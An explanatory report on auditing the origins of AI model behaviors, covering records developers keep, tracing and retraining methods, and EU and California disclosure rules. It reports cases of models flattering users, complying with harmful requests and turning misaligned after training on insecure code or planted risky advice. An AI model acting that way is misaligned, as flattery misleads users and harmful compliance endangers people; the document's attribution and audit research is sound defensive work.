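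Researchers could use the Nemotron models to test whether political censorship is inherited, because some started from the weights of Qwen, a censored model, and others did not. They could ask the models about subjects such as Tiananmen. If the Qwen-based models denied documented facts much more often than the others, Qwen's weights would be a likely source. If the models NVIDIA trained from scratch denied them too, the Qwen-written text in NVIDIA's training data would be a possible source. But many of the Qwen-based models specialize in math or programming, so they differ from the others in more than ancestry.

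A controlled version would fine-tune a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same data, such as AceReason-1.1-SFT, a public set of reasoning problems from NVIDIA. It includes answers from DeepSeek-R1, which is also censored, but both models would train on the same answers. Any difference in how often the two finished models denied the facts would then come from their starting weights.

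## The records an auditor would need

Outsiders who have only the finished model can usually show how it could have inherited a behavior, but not that it did. The company that trained the model can find out more if it kept the right records. OpenAI could trace its models' references to goblins to a reward because it still had the scores that the reward had given to individual answers.

### What to keep

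| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Parent checkpoints, with a hash of each | Which exact weights did training start from? |
| The model and prompt that produced each training example | Whose habits could the data carry? |
| Each filter and the examples it removed | Could the selection itself have taught something? |
| Reward signals, with the answers they scored and the scores | What did training actually reward? |
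| Teachers that only scored | Did a model shape the training without writing any of the data? |
| Checkpoints saved between stages | When did the behavior appear? |
| Behavioral tests at each stage | How much did each stage change it? |
| Data, specifications and rater guidelines that arrived with a purchase or hiring deal | Could the behavior have come from another company? |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so an auditor can use it to confirm that a checkpoint is the right one. Names are less reliable because, as Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) point out in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, a paper may mention only "Olmo 3 32B", which fits several checkpoints.

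An auditor would need to know which model wrote the training examples and what system prompt it was given. In the owl experiment, the owl-loving teacher was the same model as the neutral teacher, with a special system prompt added. If the records left out the prompt, the two datasets would appear to have the same origin. Some developers don't even record the model. Blank and colleagues could not calculate how prone to flattery the teachers of Tülu 3 were, because its preference data doesn't specify which model wrote each answer.

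An auditor needs the examples a filter removed, because filtering can change what a model learns from a dataset. In the deletion experiment, the student model may have learned from which chores were missing after filtering.

Reward records should include the full text of the model's answers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a behavior back to the answers a model had written during reinforcement learning, but the training logs contained only hashes of those answers. A hash can confirm that a text is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint.

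Teachers that only score a student's writing are easy to overlook, because a search of the training text would find only the student's own writing. Tang and Yen's student models still picked up some of their teachers' attitude to harm from the scores.

Saved checkpoints can quickly narrow the search for when a behavior began. OLMo 3's flattery rate rose during preference training and then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning, so Blank and colleagues could concentrate on the preference data. Checkpoints are also more useful than old test results because an auditor can run new tests on them, so a company that had never tested for flattery could still find out when it began.

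After a purchase or a hiring deal, the acquiring company should keep dated copies of everything it received and of its own guidelines as they stood just before the deal. Records of Cursor's coding sessions would also need to identify the model that produced each reply. Similar records could have helped establish what, if anything, Google contributed to Character.AI's models, a point disputed in the Garcia lawsuit. Dated guidelines show when an idea first appeared in writing, though no record can capture everything a researcher remembers from a previous job.

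### Six kinds of supply-chain fact

Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of fact about where a model comes from. The last column gives examples from the cases above.

| Kind of fact | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Cursor released Composer 2 |
| Model-weight provenance | Parent checkpoints, fine-tuning, formal distillation, merging and other changes to the weights | Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 |
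| Data provenance | Where the data came from and how developers changed it | Grok 4.5 trained on Cursor users' sessions |
| Model-mediated training influence | Models that wrote data, labels, critiques or reward signals | Grok 4.5 rewrote examples for Grok 4.6 |
| Operational control | Who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | OpenAI could stop supplying its models to Cursor |
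| Behavioral characteristics | Similarities that outsiders can measure | Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude |

To attribute a model's behavior, an auditor mostly needs records of its weights, its data, the influence of other models and its measured behavior. The auditor also needs to know who runs the service, because the operator can change the system prompt or add a filter, which may change the behavior without any training.

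Chang and colleagues suggest that a model bill of materials could list base checkpoints, major datasets, teachers, reward models and the models that wrote synthetic data. That would identify most of the possible sources of an inherited behavior. Their list omits what the filters removed, the checkpoints between stages and the guidelines given to raters, which an auditor would need to determine which of those sources the behavior came from.

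### What a register of weights would miss

Cisco has also published the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules for deciding whether one model derives from another. Under these rules, two models are related only if a chain of weight derivation connects them. In each link of the chain, one model started from the other's weights, learned from it through distillation, is an exact copy of it, or is a mechanically altered version of it, such as a compressed one.

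Cisco's rules accept three kinds of evidence: official documents that name the parent and the method, direct checks of the checkpoints, and outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. If the evidence is unclear, the rules treat the models as independent. Cisco chose this default because a mistaken link could lead to a needless security alert or a false accusation of breaking a license.

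Cisco's rules count formal distillation as a link, but not training on another model's synthetic data alone. The boundary is hard to draw because sequence distillation is itself training on text generated by a teacher model. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data blurs the distinction and says it will revise the rules as methods change.

The rules work well for licensing and inherited security flaws, but a register built on them would miss many possible sources of behavior. OLMo 3 contains no Qwen weights, so the register would probably not link it to the two Qwen models that wrote half of its preference data. Yet swapping which of those two models wrote the favored answers almost eliminated the student model's flattery.

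ModSleuth, a system built by Adhikesaven and colleagues, uses an AI agent to search papers, model descriptions and code for the models and datasets behind a release, then repeats the search for each one it finds. For four releases, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, it found 1,654 links that a second AI model confirmed from the cited sources. Only 28 were links through weights, so a record limited to weights would miss nearly all of them. Another 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. Most of the rest connected models to the datasets they trained on or to tests that guided development.

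Some chains had up to eight steps. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research model, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI's models, but some of the data came from a tool that uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. Qwen3-32B judged answers during some of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super was built on another Qwen model. In several cases, the developers had not known about a link.

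These figures don't measure how much influence each link has. Starting from another model's weights may pass on more behavior than a hundred small filters. ModSleuth also finds only links that developers have disclosed publicly, so the true number is probably higher.

### Tracing a behavior to training examples

A complete record might list hundreds of possible origins of a behavior. An auditor can first rule out those that entered training after the behavior appeared, then use tracing methods to rank the rest.

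Influence functions are the best-known tracing method. They estimate how much a model's answer would change if one training example had been missing. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of example z on answer z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. Its gradient, ∇L, measures how fast the loss rises as each weight changes. H corrects for the curvature of the loss.

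Suppose a model has two weights and the answer has a gradient of (2, 1). Ignoring H, a training example with a gradient of (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so learning it also made the answer more likely. An example with a gradient of (1, −2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so learning it should not have changed how likely the answer was.

The formula relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for large networks, such as that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested it on small language models. They removed every sentence with a particular feature, such as the reflexive pronoun "himself", and trained a second model on the rest to check that the model's ability to handle the feature depended on those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions would identify the sentences. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but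 they did not always contain the feature. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes that influence estimates may correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data.

Other methods compare activations. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 that began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training when the request included an instruction such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between its new compliant replies and its earlier refusals, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction.

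The researchers tested the result by changing the data and repeating the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 reduced the harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the labels on the highest-ranked pairs reduced them by 78%. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing the data written by four of the 20 models that produced the dataset, which is possible only if someone has recorded which model wrote what. Once they had built the probe, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

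*Concept Influence* (2026) describes a way to trace a general concept, rather than one particular answer, back to training data. According to FAR.AI's summary, models trained on a full dataset of insecure code scored about 1% for "evil" in one test, while models trained on the subset the method selected scored about 10%. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions that Anthropic has also used tracing on its own model and found datasets that had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI.

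### When tracing fails

Blank and colleagues applied Goodfire's method to flattery and found that removing the highest-ranked pairs had little effect on it. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full amount of flattery, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset and get an equally flattering model.

Rosser and Lee had a similar experience with other behaviors. They first checked their methods on a planted case, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

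| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The methods were then tested on seven behaviors that OLMo 3 showed after ordinary fine-tuning, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that the methods ranked highest worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept saying it. Removing examples had a clear effect only on refusal of harmful requests.

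Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of these behaviors. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning could bring out. If they are right, the evidence an auditor needs is in the records of the parent model, which may belong to another company. Their experiment used a small sample of the data and low-rank fine-tuning, so a full training run might give different results.

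Tracing is even harder in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model to answer one nonsense word with another by giving extra reward to some early answers that contained the second word. The tracing methods found the responsible training steps more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking the steps by size alone, without any information about the behavior, worked about as well. When Nautiyal tried to trace the behavior to individual answers, the results changed from one training run to the next.

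Retraining gave a much clearer result in a closely matched experiment. Removing the specially rewarded answers made the behavior 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

### Retraining without the suspected origin

Tracing can suggest where a behavior came from, and retraining tests whether that suspected origin mattered. The auditor needs one run that replaces the suspected origin with a neutral one and another that repeats the original training. If the test involves deleting data, the auditor also needs a run that deletes the same amount at random. These runs need several random seeds because results can vary widely between repeated runs, as they did in the deletion experiment.

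Replacing a teacher's answers is usually a better test than deleting them, as Engels and Nanda's work on Gemini's inherited traits showed.

The auditor can retrain the model from the last checkpoint saved before the suspected source of the behavior entered training. Goodfire did this and had to repeat only the preference training. Without that checkpoint, the company might have to repeat months of earlier training to test one dataset.

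### Two origins that strengthen each other

A behavior may have more than one origin, and the effects of those origins may not simply add up. In a hypothetical example, a company's model agrees with users' false claims in 40% of tests. The auditor suspects that two things contribute to this: the fine-tuning examples, which a teacher model generated, and a reward based on users' ratings. The company trains four versions of the model, with both, with neither, and with each alone.

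| | Neutral reward | Suspected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher | 10% | 20% |
| Suspected teacher | 16% | 40% |

The two origins together add 30 points. Alone, the teacher adds 6 and the reward adds 10, which makes only 16. The other 14 points appear only when both are present:

40 − 16 − 20 + 10 = 14.

This could happen because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. The teacher makes flattering answers more common, so reinforcement learning has more of them to strengthen.

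Removing one origin at a time would give a different impression. The rate falls from 40% to 20% without the suspected teacher, and to 16% without the suspected reward. These drops of 20 and 24 percentage points add up to 44, which is more than the whole increase. A company that attributed 20 points to the teacher and 24 to the reward would count their interaction twice.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the 30 points. It averages what each origin adds with and without the other. The teacher's share is (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points, and the reward's is (10 + 24) / 2 = 17. These shares add up to 30, but splitting the interaction equally between the two origins is only a convention. The four measured rates are more useful to a company deciding what to fix, because they show that replacing either origin would remove most of the problem.

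When a behavior has two origins, removing one at a time may also fail to reveal either. If either origin alone produced the behavior at a rate of 38% and both together produced 40%, removing one would lower the rate by only two points, and each would look harmless. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a reason to test combinations, because it included several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone.

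The number of training runs doubles with each possible origin. Five origins have 32 combinations, which take 96 runs with three seeds each. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls methods of this type computationally infeasible, even for moderately sized models, when the methods divide credit among individual examples. Auditors would have to limit the full comparison to two or three likely origins.

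### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, including fine-tuning data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary can help reveal whether a developer distilled one model from another.

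A provider that trains on text from a general-purpose model already on the market must name that model. It must give some information about any other models whose text it uses, including its own unreleased ones. It doesn't have to say which examples came from each model or give the exact mix of its data, and it reports the total amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges.

A company that modifies another's model may become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally applies when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company must then name the model it modified, but it has to describe only the data used for the modification. The Commission's template also includes a link to the original model's summary where one exists. Cursor estimates that its training of Composer 2 used about three times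 as much compute as the Kimi base, so it would probably have to name Kimi in the European Union. But Tang and Yen changed their student models' attitude to harm with only 6,943 answers, which takes far less compute than any such threshold.

The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers training methods, what the model is designed to optimize, where the data came from and how the provider selected it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training content.

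The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, evaluating models, obtaining access to them and ordering changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

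California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and effective January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how they cleaned the data and whether they used synthetic data. They don't have to name the models that generated the synthetic data. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't address where a model's behavior comes from.

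Bills of materials are machine-readable lists of what a piece of software contains. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models and datasets. They can record a model's ancestors and the hashes of its files, but the existence of a format doesn't oblige anyone to record this information.

| Record | EU public summary | EU technical documentation | California's AB 2013 | SPDX and CycloneDX |
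|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoints | Name only, for larger modifications | Partly, under training methods | No | Yes, with hashes |
| Source of each example | Names of models, not individual examples | General origin of the data | Only whether there was synthetic data | Whole datasets |
| Filters and removed data | Copyright and illegal content only | General methods | General description | General description |
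| Reward signals and scores | No | General aim, not scores | No | No dedicated field |
| Teachers that only scored | Unclear | Possibly, under training methods | No | No dedicated field |
| Saved checkpoints | No | No | No | Possible |
| Tests at each stage | No | Test results for systemic-risk models | No | Test results, but not by stage |
| Material from a deal | User data and datasets in general terms | General origin of the data | Sources or owners of datasets | Datasets only |

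An auditor using these documents could identify some parent and teacher models but could rarely trace a behavior to one of them. The largest gap is in reinforcement learning, where none of the four documents requires the individual scores that OpenAI used to find the source of the goblins in its models' output.

### Trade secrets, cost and false records

Companies have good reasons not to publish such records. The data mix, reward design and rater instructions are among their most valuable secrets, and the Commission kept its public summary general partly to protect them. Conversation logs can also contain users' private information.

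An auditor could examine the records confidentially. The files could stay on the company's computers while the auditor ran searches and saw only totals, such as how many fine-tuning examples each outside model generated. The public would learn the conclusion, the method and the size of the effect. The auditor would have to choose the searches, since the company could avoid embarrassing ones. The AI Act offers a partial precedent, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and requires confidentiality.

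Storing checkpoints costs little. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.5 trillion weights takes up about three terabytes. Retraining costs much more, even if the company repeats only one stage. It could use a smaller model or a sample of the data, as Rosser and Lee did, but the results might not apply to the original model. In the number experiments, the training settings alone could determine whether a preference was passed on, so a small test that finds an effect is more informative than one that finds nothing.

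A company could also falsify its records, for example by leaving out a teacher model or backdating a guideline. Signing the records makes later changes detectable. When the company creates a file, it calculates the file's hash, signs the hash with a secret key and deposits it with an outside organization. If someone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the deposited one. But a signature can't show that the record was true when the company signed it.

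Auditors would need to check some entries independently. They could rerun part of the training from a saved checkpoint, using the recorded data, and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. They could also compare the weights with those of the claimed parent. Shang and colleagues designed their test to catch both developers who hide a model's parent and people who falsely claim to have made it. Cisco's toolkit can search for an undeclared parent among roughly 150 base models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

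A hidden teacher that supplied only text or scores would be harder to find. The supplier's traffic logs or an employee might reveal it. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies.

Analysis of accurate records can still be misleading, because different tracing methods can identify different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a preferred claim and ignore negative results from other methods. To prevent this, the auditor and the company could agree on the behavior, the neutral replacement and the method before either sees any results.
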